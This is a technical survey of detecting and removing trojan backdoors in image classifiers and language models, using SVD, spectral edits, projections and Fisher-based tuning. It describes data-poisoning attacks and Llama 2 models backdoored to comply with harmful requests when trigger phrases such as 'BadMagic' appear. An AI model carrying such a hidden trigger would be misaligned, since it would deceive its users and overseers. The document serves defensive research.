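# Removing backdoors from neural networks by weight editing and spectral methods

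## Backdoors, singular values and how a repair is scored

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs, so its users have little reason to suspect anything. Removing a backdoor means changing the network so that the trigger stops working, without harming the network's performance on other inputs.

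One family of repairs edits the trained weights directly. These methods treat a layer's weights, or the change that fine-tuning made to them, as a matrix. They use the singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the matrix into simple parts, each scaled by a singular value, and then shrink, retune or delete some of the parts. This appeals because there are few values to adjust. A layer with tens of thousands of weights may have only a few dozen singular values. It is much less clear that such a small edit can remove a backdoor without changing the network's other behavior.

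### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack as a threat to people who outsource the training of a network or download a trained one. The attacker poisons the training set by copying some of its images, stamping the trigger on the copies and giving them the label he wants, then trains as usual.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Suppose an attacker wants a network trained on it to classify aeroplanes as birds whenever the image carries a small mark. He adds the mark at the same spot in 250 aeroplane pictures and labels them "bird". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ran attacks of this kind with marks as small as one pixel. The resulting networks classified about 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same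 as networks trained on clean data, and assigned close to 90% of the marked test images to the attacker's class.

The network learns this association because the mark is the only feature of a poisoned picture that accounts for the label "bird". Everything else in the picture points to "aeroplane". Tran and colleagues suggest that training therefore pushes the network to amplify the mark's signal in its internal representations. If so, some layers should respond unusually strongly along some direction, which is a large part of why researchers look for backdoors among singular values.

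Checking the network on clean images does not expose the attack. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digit on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In every case, the backdoored network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the marked digits. In their traffic-sign experiment, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the detector classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

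Four attacks recur in the results on image classifiers:

- BadNets overwrites a fixed patch of the image with a fixed pattern, as in the example above.
- Blend mixes a whole second picture $k$ (a cartoon, or random noise) faintly into the input $x$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ for a small $\alpha$. It comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.
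- WaNet adds no pattern and instead bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, also train on randomly warped images with correct labels, so that only the attacker's own warp sets off the backdoor.
- Input-aware attacks generate a different small patch for every image, and a patch made for one image does not work on another. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, list this attack as IAB.

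In most experiments, the backdoor makes the model assign every triggered image to a single target class, a setting known as all-to-one. In the all-to-all setting, the model assigns each triggered image to the class after its true one, so it classifies a triggered 3 as a 4.

### What the defender has, and how to score a repair

The defender usually starts from a finished model. Organisations get models from vendors and open repositories and can often see little or none of the training data, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. This is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on trojans run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. For this reason, the programme concentrated on defences that work after training.

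*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical defender, who can read and change all the weights and has a clean dataset 0.1% to 10% the size of the training data, or 50 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The defender may use the paper's Fast FIP method, which tunes only singular values. Only the attacker knows the trigger. The defender may not know whether the model has a backdoor, so the repair must also leave a model without one unharmed. Some other methods need no data.

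Two numbers measure the outcome. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a target class $t$, with $x_b$ the triggered version of an image $x$ whose true class is $y$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\#\{x : y\neq t \text{ and } f(x_b)=t\}}{\#\{x : y\neq t\}}.$$

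Dunnett and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, as the formula does. Otherwise a ten-class model with no backdoor would get an ASR of about 10% just by classifying those images correctly.

A repair has to be judged on both ACC and ASR. Nguyen and Tran's backdoored CIFAR-10 network has a high ACC of 94.15%, but its ASR is 99.55%. A model that labels every image "cat" has an ASR of zero if the attacker's target was "bird", but it is useless because only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, which makes its ACC 10%. Weight editing risks this second kind of failure, since doing enough damage to a network also removes its backdoor.

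Reporting ACC and ASR separately, before and after the repair, preserves information that a single score loses. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) scores the defender as ACC minus ASR, which gives the all-cat model a suitably low 0.10 but trades the two quantities one for one. A repair that ends at 94% ACC and 10% ASR therefore gets the same 0.84 as one that ends at 84% ACC and 0% ASR, although a hospital and a photo-sorting app would be unlikely to choose the same one.

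Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) don't measure whether a repaired network classifies triggered inputs correctly. If the network labels a triggered aeroplane a ship, and ship is not the attacker's target class, the ASR falls but the label is still wrong. Some papers therefore also report the share of triggered inputs that the network labels correctly, called recovery accuracy or label correction rate.

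Researchers can measure ASR because they plant the backdoors they test on, but a real defender has no triggered images and can measure only ACC. Dunnett and colleagues point out that this defender cannot tune a method's settings against ASR, so a method that works only at carefully chosen settings is less useful in practice than its published figures suggest. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

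### The older repairs

Repairs are usually compared with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). Fine-tuning continues training on clean data. In 2018 Liu and colleagues explained why it can fail: some neurons are inactive on clean images and activate only on triggered ones, so gradient descent on clean images does little to change their weights. Their fine-pruning first deletes the neurons in the last convolutional layer that are least active on clean inputs, stopping when accuracy on held-out data drops too far, and then fine-tunes what remains. On a backdoored speech recogniser with an ASR of 77%, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR to 43.5%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 2% and lowered ACC only from 99.0% to 98.8%. On a traffic-sign attack that counted any wrong answer as a success, fine-pruning still left an ASR of about 29%. ANP, which followed a few years later,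 looks for small changes to the weights that raise the error on clean data the most. It then learns a mask over the network's filters that keeps the error low under those changes, and deletes the filters with the lowest mask values. Karim and colleagues note that ANP performs worse when the clean set is very small, and that a deletion threshold suited to one dataset or attack may not suit another.

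These baselines are old but still hard to beat. Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen repairs against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments that varied the dataset, the architecture and the amount of clean data. No pruning method improved on fine-pruning's median results. Two of the newer fine-tuning methods had a lower median ASR than plain fine-tuning but lost some clean accuracy. Most methods' results also varied widely between settings, so beating fine-pruning on one dataset and one architecture is fairly weak evidence that a method is better.

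### Singular values, projections and kernels

A layer's weight matrix $W$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, turns an input vector $x$ of length $n$ into an output $Wx$ of length $m$. The SVD writes the matrix as a sum:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0.$$

The $v_i$ are input directions of length one, all perpendicular to each other, and the $u_i$ are the matching output directions. Together they are the singular vectors. Each term does one thing: it measures how much of $v_i$ the input contains, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and sends the result out along $u_i$, so that $Wv_i=\sigma_i u_i$. The number of terms, $r$, is the rank of the matrix. It can never exceed the smaller of $m$ and $n$. The largest singular value is the spectral norm,

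$$\|W\|_2=\sigma_1=\max_{x\ne 0}\frac{\|Wx\|}{\|x\|},$$

which is the most that the layer can stretch any input.

A two-by-two case shows the idea:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches the direction $(1,1)$ by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of $(1,-1)$ unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1 and its spectral norm is 3. If a trigger excited the direction $(1,1)$, a repairer could lower the singular value of 3 without changing either direction. A change to the singular values alone is called a spectral shift.

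A repairer could also remove the direction altogether, with a projection. For a direction $d$ of length one, there are two versions:

$$W' = W\,(I-dd^{\top}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad W' = (I-dd^{\top})\,W.$$

The left-hand edit makes the layer blind to $d$ in its input, and the right-hand edit stops the layer from writing anything along $d$ in its output. In the example, with $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, both give

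$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which is just the original matrix without its larger part. That neat result depends on $d$ being a singular vector. With $d=(1,0)$ the left-hand edit sets the first column to zero, which takes a piece out of both parts at once. A direction that a repairer finds by some other route, for instance by comparing the network's activations on different inputs, will generally cut across the singular vectors in this way.

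In image networks, the weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, the kernel, which must be reshaped into a matrix before its singular values can be edited. The kernel has size $c_{\text{out}}\times c_{\text{in}}\times h\times w$, with one filter per output channel and, in each filter, an $h\times w$ window of weights for every input channel. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 3 × 3 window has 36,864 weights. At each position in the image, the layer takes a block of $64\times3\times3=576$ numbers and computes one weighted sum of them per filter. Writing each filter as a row of 576 numbers turns the kernel into a 64 × 576 matrix $K$, and multiplying $K$ by the flattened block gives exactly the layer's output at that position, before any bias. $K$ has at most 64 singular values. After editing them, the repairer reshapes the matrix back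 into a kernel, which the layer uses in the same way as the original.

CLP, a pruning method that uses no data, flattens the weights differently. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, CLP reshapes each filter into its own matrix of size $c_{\text{in}}\times(hw)$, here 64 × 9, and uses the largest singular value to help decide whether to delete the filter. The two reshapings produce different singular values from the same weights, so values from different methods are not directly comparable. The spectral norm of $K$ also understates how much the layer can stretch a whole image, because neighbouring blocks overlap. When the window moves one pixel at a time, a single pixel can enter up to $hw$ blocks, so the layer may stretch its input by up to $\sqrt{hw}$ times the norm of $K$, or three times the norm for a 3 × 3 window.

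### Spectral signatures solve a different problem

A well-known defence with a confusingly similar name, the spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues, also uses the SVD. Spectral signatures are traces that poisoned examples leave in a network's internal representations, and the method uses them to clean the training set without editing any weights.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, he records the representation $R(x_i)$ of every training image at some late layer, subtracts the class average $\hat R$, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The first right singular vector $v$ of that matrix is the direction in which the images of the class differ most. Each image gets the score

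$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as he thinks the attacker could have planted, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. This works when the squared distance between the averages of the poisoned and clean images is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, provided that the poisoned images make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class and neither group has variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, mixing marked aeroplanes into the bird class raised the top singular value from about 1,194 to about 1,613. After removal and retraining, Tran and colleagues often brought the misclassification rate for triggered images to within 1% of that of a network that had never seen poisoned data.

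The method is still used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models trained on program code. But the method requires the poisoned training set and the means to retrain the model. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model has neither, so the matrix they decompose has to come from the network's own weights.

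## Choosing what to decompose and what to change

Repairing a trained network requires choosing which matrix to decompose and how to change the weights. The matrix can be a layer's weights, the weight update (the fine-tuned weights minus those of the base model) or the layer's activations on a set of inputs. The edit can either rescale the singular values or project out a direction.

Which edit works depends on how the trigger's direction lies relative to the layer's singular vectors. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this.

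### One layer, two possible triggers

Take the layer

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\1.6&-1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer maps $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(5,\,0)$ and $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ to $(0,\,2)$. These inputs are perpendicular and have length one, and their outputs are also perpendicular, so the inputs are the layer's input singular vectors, with singular values 5 and 2.

Suppose that the trigger lies along $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and clean inputs lie along $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Cutting the singular value of 5 to 1 gives

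$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.6&-1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trigger's output falls from $(5,\,0)$ to $(1,\,0)$, while a clean input still produces $(0,\,2)$. In this case the repairer changes only one number, and would need no data if they had guessed that the largest singular value was the suspicious one.

Now keep the same layer, but let the trigger be $(1,\,0)$ and the clean input $(0,\,1)$. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the singular values after any edit, the outputs are

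$$W'\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\,\sigma_1\\0.8\,\sigma_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\,\sigma_1\\-0.6\,\sigma_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing either singular value alters both the trigger's output and the clean output. Cutting the singular value of 5 to 1 changes the trigger's output from $(3,\,1.6)$ to $(0.6,\,1.6)$, but it also changes the clean output from $(4,\,-1.2)$ to $(0.8,\,-1.2)$. Reducing the trigger's output to zero requires setting both singular values to zero, which makes the layer output zero for every input.

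A projection does much better here. Removing $d=(1,\,0)$ from the layer's input gives

$$W(I-dd^{\top})=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&-1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trigger now has no effect, and the clean input still produces $(4,\,-1.2)$. Adding the trigger to the clean input gives $(1,\,1)$, which also produces $(4,\,-1.2)$.

The same reasoning holds for a layer of any size. Changing the singular values from $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_i'$ changes the output for an input $x$ by

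$$\sum_i(\sigma_i'-\sigma_i)\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i,$$

and projecting out $d$ changes it by $-(d\cdot x)\,Wd$. A clean input escapes unharmed if it has no component along the directions that the repairer edits, and otherwise the damage grows with that component. Projection is no exception. If clean inputs in the example lay along $(0.6,\,0.8)$, removing $(1,\,0)$ would change their output from $(5,\,0)$ to $(3.2,\,-0.96)$. Clean inputs to a real layer vary in many directions, so some overlap with the trigger is likely, and the practical question is how much.

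Rescaling changes the layer only along its own singular vectors. The 64 × 576 kernel matrix of the previous section has at most 64 singular values to adjust, which keeps the search small, but rescaling helps only if the backdoor aligns with a few of the singular vectors. Projection works with any direction in the 576-dimensional input space, but the right one is hard to find because nothing in $W$ itself distinguishes $(1,\,0)$ from other directions.

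### What the repairer needs for each option

A copy of the base model can reveal the direction. Suppose that the example layer started out as $W_0$ and that fine-tuning on poisoned data added $\Delta W$:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&-1.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1.6&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update has a single nonzero singular value, 3.4, and its input direction is exactly $(1,\,0)$. Decomposing the update finds this direction, which decomposing $W$ did not, and deleting that one component restores the base layer.

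The example is easy because fine-tuning added only the backdoor to this layer. A real update also includes changes for the task the owner wanted the model to learn, so the repairer has to work out which parts come from the backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents OrthoPurify, which briefly fine-tunes the base model on a small clean dataset and looks for directions in the suspect update that the clean update lacks.

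Triggered inputs can be used instead of the base model to find the backdoor direction. If a layer receives $(0,\,1)$ from a clean input and $(1,\,1)$ from the same input with the trigger, subtracting the first from the second gives $(1,\,0)$. NEEDLE, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), estimates a backdoor direction in a language model from the difference between average activations on triggered and clean inputs, then edits the weights to remove it.

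The table also includes two methods that decompose the weights themselves. One is Karim and colleagues' Fast FIP. The other, Clean and Compact, shrinks large singular values without using any data.

| Decomposed | Changed | Clean data | Clean base model | Triggered inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Singular values, retuned by training | Yes, a small set | No | No | Fast FIP |
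| Weights | Large singular values, shrunk by rule | No | No | No | Clean and Compact |
| Weight update | Directions, removed by projection | Yes, a small set | Yes | No | OrthoPurify, from Yang and colleagues |
| Activations | A direction, removed from the weights | Yes, ordinary prompts | No | Yes | NEEDLE, from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* |

Triggered inputs are the hardest of these to get. A defender might have some after catching an attack in progress or reconstructing the trigger. A base model is easy to get if someone made the network by fine-tuning a well-known open model, but may not exist if a vendor trained the network from scratch. The methods that need the least from the defender depend most on the backdoor aligning with the layer's own singular vectors.

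### Singular values as features for a detector

All of these methods assume that a backdoor changes something a decomposition can detect. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from research on identifying backdoored models, not repairing them.

Several teams in the TrojAI programme used singular values to detect poisoned models. Reese and colleagues describe how one team, Perspecta-IUB, reshaped each convolutional kernel into a matrix, computed its SVD and kept the largest singular values along with their maximum, minimum and mean. The team fed these to a classifier, together with simple statistics and histograms of the weights. Another team, ICSI, used the largest singular values, the entropy of the spectrum, matrix norms, ranks and other statistics to train classifiers such as random forests on models already labelled as clean or poisoned.

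ICSI's detector often worked well, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three rounds of malware-detection models, 0.99 and 0.95 in two rounds of reinforcement learning, 0.95 for language models and 0.75 for object detectors. These figures are for all the weight statistics combined, so they do not measure how much the singular values contributed.

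A detector with a high AUC can still give poor probabilities. In the malware round with an AUC of 0.72, the detector's cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.97. Answering "50%" for every model would have given a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.69.

A comparison by a third team, SRI, suggests that summaries of the spectrum miss part of the trace a backdoor leaves. In a round of malware detectors for PDF files, a classifier that used histograms of weights and eigenvalues had an AUC of 0.67, while one that learned from the raw weight matrices reached 0.80. SRI could use the raw matrices only because the models had a few small linear layers. Ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more memory than its graphics card had.

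ICSI's detection accuracy also fell as the models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, which are harder to see than the larger changes a small network needs. They add that larger models yield more features, so the detector needs more labelled models to learn from, which could explain some of the decline.

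### Comparing two versions of a model

A defender who trusts the previous version of a model can check whether the latest update looks normal. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a detector based on this idea. Its "spectra" are histograms of activation values, not singular values, so MIST provides evidence about what backdoors do inside a network but does not test the SVD.

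MIST first measures how harmless updates change a network. It splits the trusted training data in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other, and repeats this 15 times with different splits. For each class, it takes the clean test images that the network assigns to that class and makes a histogram of the last convolutional layer's values before the nonlinear function is applied. It then measures the distance between the histograms from before and after fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning run gives $C$ distances, one for each of the $C$ classes.

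When a real update arrives, MIST computes the same list, $x$, and compares it with the rehearsals using their mean $\mu$ and a stabilised estimate $\hat\Sigma$ of their covariance:

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The method flags the update if $D^2$ exceeds the 99.9th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $C$ degrees of freedom. The defender needs the original clean training data and a clean earlier version of the model, but no triggered inputs.

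Pasini and colleagues tested eight attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack, on ResNet18 with four image datasets. For each combination of attack and dataset, they tested ten poisoned updates and ten clean ones. Detection accuracy averaged 0.95. It was 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.95 on house numbers, 1.00 on traffic signs and 0.86 on the CelebA face dataset. The best of three existing detectors averaged 0.75, but those detectors do not have a clean earlier version of the model for comparison.

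MIST's errors were uneven, which the average doesn't show. It flagged none of the clean updates, so all its mistakes were missed backdoors. Summed over all attacks, it caught 286 of 320 poisoned updates. Of the 34 it missed, 23 were on CelebA, where it caught only five of the ten WaNet updates.

The distances also grow with clean fine-tuning. When Pasini and colleagues added one more clean round before the test, MIST's accuracy fell to 0.89, mainly because it began to flag clean updates. They also assume that new data resembles the old, so MIST might well flag a clean update that trains the model on a new kind of image.

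### Monitoring a language model with its weight update

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply the SVD directly to the weight update of a language model. Their method, WeightWatch, uses the output projection matrices of the attention mechanism and the feed-forward block in each layer. For each matrix, it subtracts the base model's weights, decomposes the difference and keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, for a total of 40 directions per layer.

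While the model runs, WeightWatch then measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each of these directions, and records the lowest and highest values seen in ordinary conversations. It flags an input if its similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range. After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with $t$ directions the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$.

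Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The nine set-ups covered several triggers and three ways of planting the backdoor: training LoRA adapters, fine-tuning all the weights, and poisoning the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. In eight of the nine, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had finished its answer. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%.

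The exception was a LoRA model, with 67%. Any one of "BadMagic", "2024" or "OpenAI" triggered its backdoor, and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to the last two, which are common in the conversations they used to set the ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three made-up words as triggers, the figure rose only to 70%, though the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. Common words therefore seem to explain only part of the problem.

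Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, without subtracting the base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. This fits the two-by-two example, where a direction was visible in the SVD of the update but not in the SVD of $W$.

In one of the models with poisoned feedback, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest ranked only twelfth by singular value in its matrix. Deleting just the few largest components of that update would have left the direction in place.

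### From finding a trace to removing the backdoor

Restoring a layer's original singular values can fail to remove a backdoor, even when the backdoor changed them. In the two-by-two example, the base layer $W_0$ has singular values of about 4.18 and 0, and the backdoored layer $W$ has 5 and 2, so any detector that compared the two spectra would notice the difference. Suppose a repairer gives $W$ the singular values of $W_0$ but keeps its singular vectors. The detector would no longer find a difference, but the trigger's output would only change from $(3,\,1.6)$ to about $(2.51,\,0)$, keeping 74% of its length. The edit would also change the clean output from $(4,\,-1.2)$ to about $(3.34,\,0)$.

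A backdoor can also leave the singular values almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that backdoored and clean updates to the same vision-language model had nearly identical singular values and differed in only a few directions.

Detection is also easier than repair because a detector needs to find only one sign of the backdoor, and WeightWatch can find it in any of more than a thousand directions. A repair has to block every route by which the trigger can produce the attacker's output, and there may be several, in different layers. The TrojAI detectors return a probability for the whole model, so they do not identify any of these routes, and MIST's histograms do not correspond to particular weights. If MIST flags an update, the defender can reject it and keep the previous version, but learns little about how to repair the new one.

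Zhong and Raghunathan directly compared detecting a behaviour with changing it, although they tested unlearning (fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic) rather than backdoors. They checked whether WeightWatch could flag questions on the forgotten topic, and then whether removing the flagged directions from the activations would bring the knowledge back. This edit, called steering, does not change the weights.

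In tests of WeightWatch on two models trained to forget material, the behaviour that was easier to detect was harder to change by steering. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, WeightWatch flagged 91% of the conversations, but steering mostly failed. The steered model's answer to a question about the giant spider Aragog referred to the Harry Potter books again, but it attributed them to R.L. Stine and placed the spider on a planet called Hexaria. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, WeightWatch flagged only 36% of the conversations, but steering restored 77% of the lost score on a biology test. To get this result, Zhong and Raghunathan loosened the settings so that the method intervened more often, which raised the false alarm rate to 8.5%.

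## Tuning only the singular values with a small clean dataset

Fast FIP adjusts the singular values of every layer by training on a small set of clean images, so the repairer does not have to guess which singular values serve the backdoor. Karim and colleagues presented it in October 2024 at CCS, a computer security conference. It needs less computation than their method FIP, which tunes all the weights. Both minimise the same objective, so the effect of that objective has to be separated from the effect of tuning only singular values.

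### The procedure

The repairer does the following for every layer at once:

1. Reshape the layer's kernel into a matrix with one row per filter, and compute its SVD.
2. Freeze the singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$.
3. Give each singular value $\sigma_i$ an adjustable shift $\delta_i$, which starts at zero.
4. Rebuild the weights as
$$\hat W=\sum_i \max(0,\ \sigma_i+\delta_i)\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$
5. Run clean images through the rebuilt network, compute the objective, and move the shifts a small step in the direction that lowers it.

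Steps 4 and 5 repeat until training ends, and the repairer keeps the final weights.

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as a ReLU, keeps the singular values from going negative. In the previous section's layer, with singular values 5 and 2, shifting the larger value by −4 gives the edit that cut the trigger's output from 5 to 1. Shifting the smaller value by −3 would make it −1 and reverse that component's output, but the ReLU sets it to zero, which deletes the component. The gradient through a deleted component is also zero, so training usually leaves it deleted.

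Freezing the singular vectors also limits what clean images can teach the layer. For an input $x$, let $g$ be the derivative of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) with respect to the layer's output. As long as the singular value stays positive, the derivative with respect to its shift is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial\delta_i}=(u_i\cdot g)\,(v_i\cdot x).$$

If clean images have no component along $v_i$, the second factor is zero, and errors on those images do not change $\sigma_i$. In the easy case of the previous section, clean inputs have no component along the trigger's direction, so their classification errors do not change the singular value of 5 that the repairer wants to cut. Plain fine-tuning has a similar problem with neurons that only the trigger activates. For tuning to reduce the trigger's singular value, either the trigger must share some directions with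 clean images, or another part of the objective must change that value.

For CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues trained for 50 passes over 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, they trained for only two passes over 3% of the training set.

### Where singular-value tuning came from

The technique comes from image generation. Robb, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Generative Adversarial Networks*, adapted a trained image generator to a new subject from a handful of pictures by training its singular values and freezing its singular vectors. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SVDiff*, did the same for text-to-image models. They used the term "spectral shift" and the same ReLU formula as Fast FIP. Both papers used the technique to avoid overfitting to very few examples, which is also a risk when repairing a network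 with 500 clean images. Karim and colleagues cite neither paper.

*Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025) has since applied the idea to language models, using reinforcement learning to specialise a model for different tasks by rescaling its singular values. Later backdoor repairs such as OrthoPurify and NEEDLE use projection instead.

### The objective

Fast FIP chooses the shifts that minimise

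$$\mathcal L(\delta)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}L_r .$$

$\mathcal L$ is the cross-entropy on the clean images, the usual training loss for a classifier. Each image contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to its correct label. An image contributes about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 if it is 0.1.

$\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the trace of the Fisher information matrix. To compute it, take the log-probability of an image's correct label, differentiate it with respect to every parameter, square the derivatives and add them up. The average over the clean images is the trace:

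$$\mathrm{Tr}(F)=\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(x)_y\big\|^2 .$$

A large trace means that small changes to the parameters $\theta$ would change the network's predictions a lot. For CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues multiplied the trace by $\eta_F=0.001$ and computed its gradient only once every ten steps.

The trace can change singular values that the cross-entropy leaves alone. Derivatives for the preceding layer's weights pass backwards through $W$, so their squared size contains the factor

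$$\|W^{\top}g\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(u_i\cdot g)^2 ,$$

leaving aside the nonlinear function between the layers. This factor doesn't contain $v_i\cdot x$. Lowering $\sigma_i$ therefore lowers the trace even if no clean image has a component along $v_i$, provided that the loss depends on the output along $u_i$. In the example layer with $g=(1,\,1)$, the factor is $25+4=29$. Cutting the singular value of 5 to 1 reduces it to 5 and leaves the clean output unchanged. Karim and colleagues do not discuss this mechanism, but it is one way in which the trace could help to remove a backdoor that clean images never activate.

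The last term limits the damage to clean accuracy:

$$L_r=\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2 .$$

Here $\bar\theta$ holds the parameters of the backdoored network, and $\bar F_{ii}$ is the Fisher value of parameter $i$, which the repairer computes once on the clean images before training. The value is large if predictions on clean images depend heavily on that parameter. Moving a parameter with a Fisher value of 4 by 0.1 adds 0.04 to $L_r$, but the same move adds only 0.0001 if the Fisher value is 0.01. The repair can therefore change parameters that matter little for clean images, which may include the ones the backdoor relies on. The penalty also discourages changes to parameters that serve both the backdoor and ordinary classification.

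This penalty is also older than Fast FIP. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used it in 2017 to stop a network from forgetting an old task while it learned a new one, and Karim and colleagues credited them in a paper on backdoor removal that preceded Fast FIP. The published formula for Fast FIP does not specify whether $F$ and $L_r$ refer to the weights or the singular values.

### The sharp-minima explanation

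Karim and colleagues chose the Fisher trace because they believe backdoored networks sit in unusually sharp minima of the loss. In a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. The standard measure of sharpness is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. A step of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\varepsilon^2$.

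Karim and colleagues report that repairing a BadNets network trained on CIFAR-10 reduced $\lambda_{\max}$ from 573.8 to 2.79. By that formula, a step of length 0.1 would raise the loss by about 2.9 before the repair and by about 0.014 after it. Across eight attacks, $\lambda_{\max}$ was between 514 and 718 before repair and between 1.2 and 6.5 afterwards. It was 20.13 for a network without a backdoor and 616.35 for one backdoored by the Trojan attack. This difference appeared during training, as the backdoored networks became good at both classifying clean images and responding to the trigger.

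Their explanation is that a backdoored network has to fit two kinds of data, clean and poisoned, which forces it into a sharper minimum. Moving it to a flatter minimum should then remove the backdoor. Computing the Hessian at every training step would be too expensive, so they replace it with the Fisher trace:

$$\lambda_{\max}\le \mathrm{Tr}(H)\approx\mathrm{Tr}(F).$$

The inequality holds at a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative. The approximation is good if the network's predicted probabilities match how often each label is correct, but it can be poor for a network that fits its data closely. For example, if a two-class classifier with a single weight and an input of 1 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the curvature is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, but the Fisher term for that label is $0.1^2=0.01$.

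Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem to support the explanation. Its upper bound on the curvature of the loss is higher for a backdoored network than for a clean one. The proof relies on an informal argument that a few weights carry the backdoor, so a slight change to them greatly changes the gradient on triggered images. Even if that argument is right, the bound applies to all possible weights, and a higher bound does not mean that training ends at a sharp point. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee that the method removes a backdoor.

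### The predecessor that tunes only the last layer

The sharp-minima explanation first appeared with a different repair. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns the features computed by the other layers into class scores. They minimised the cross-entropy plus the clean-data penalty, without the Fisher trace. The Fisher matrix entered through the update rule instead:

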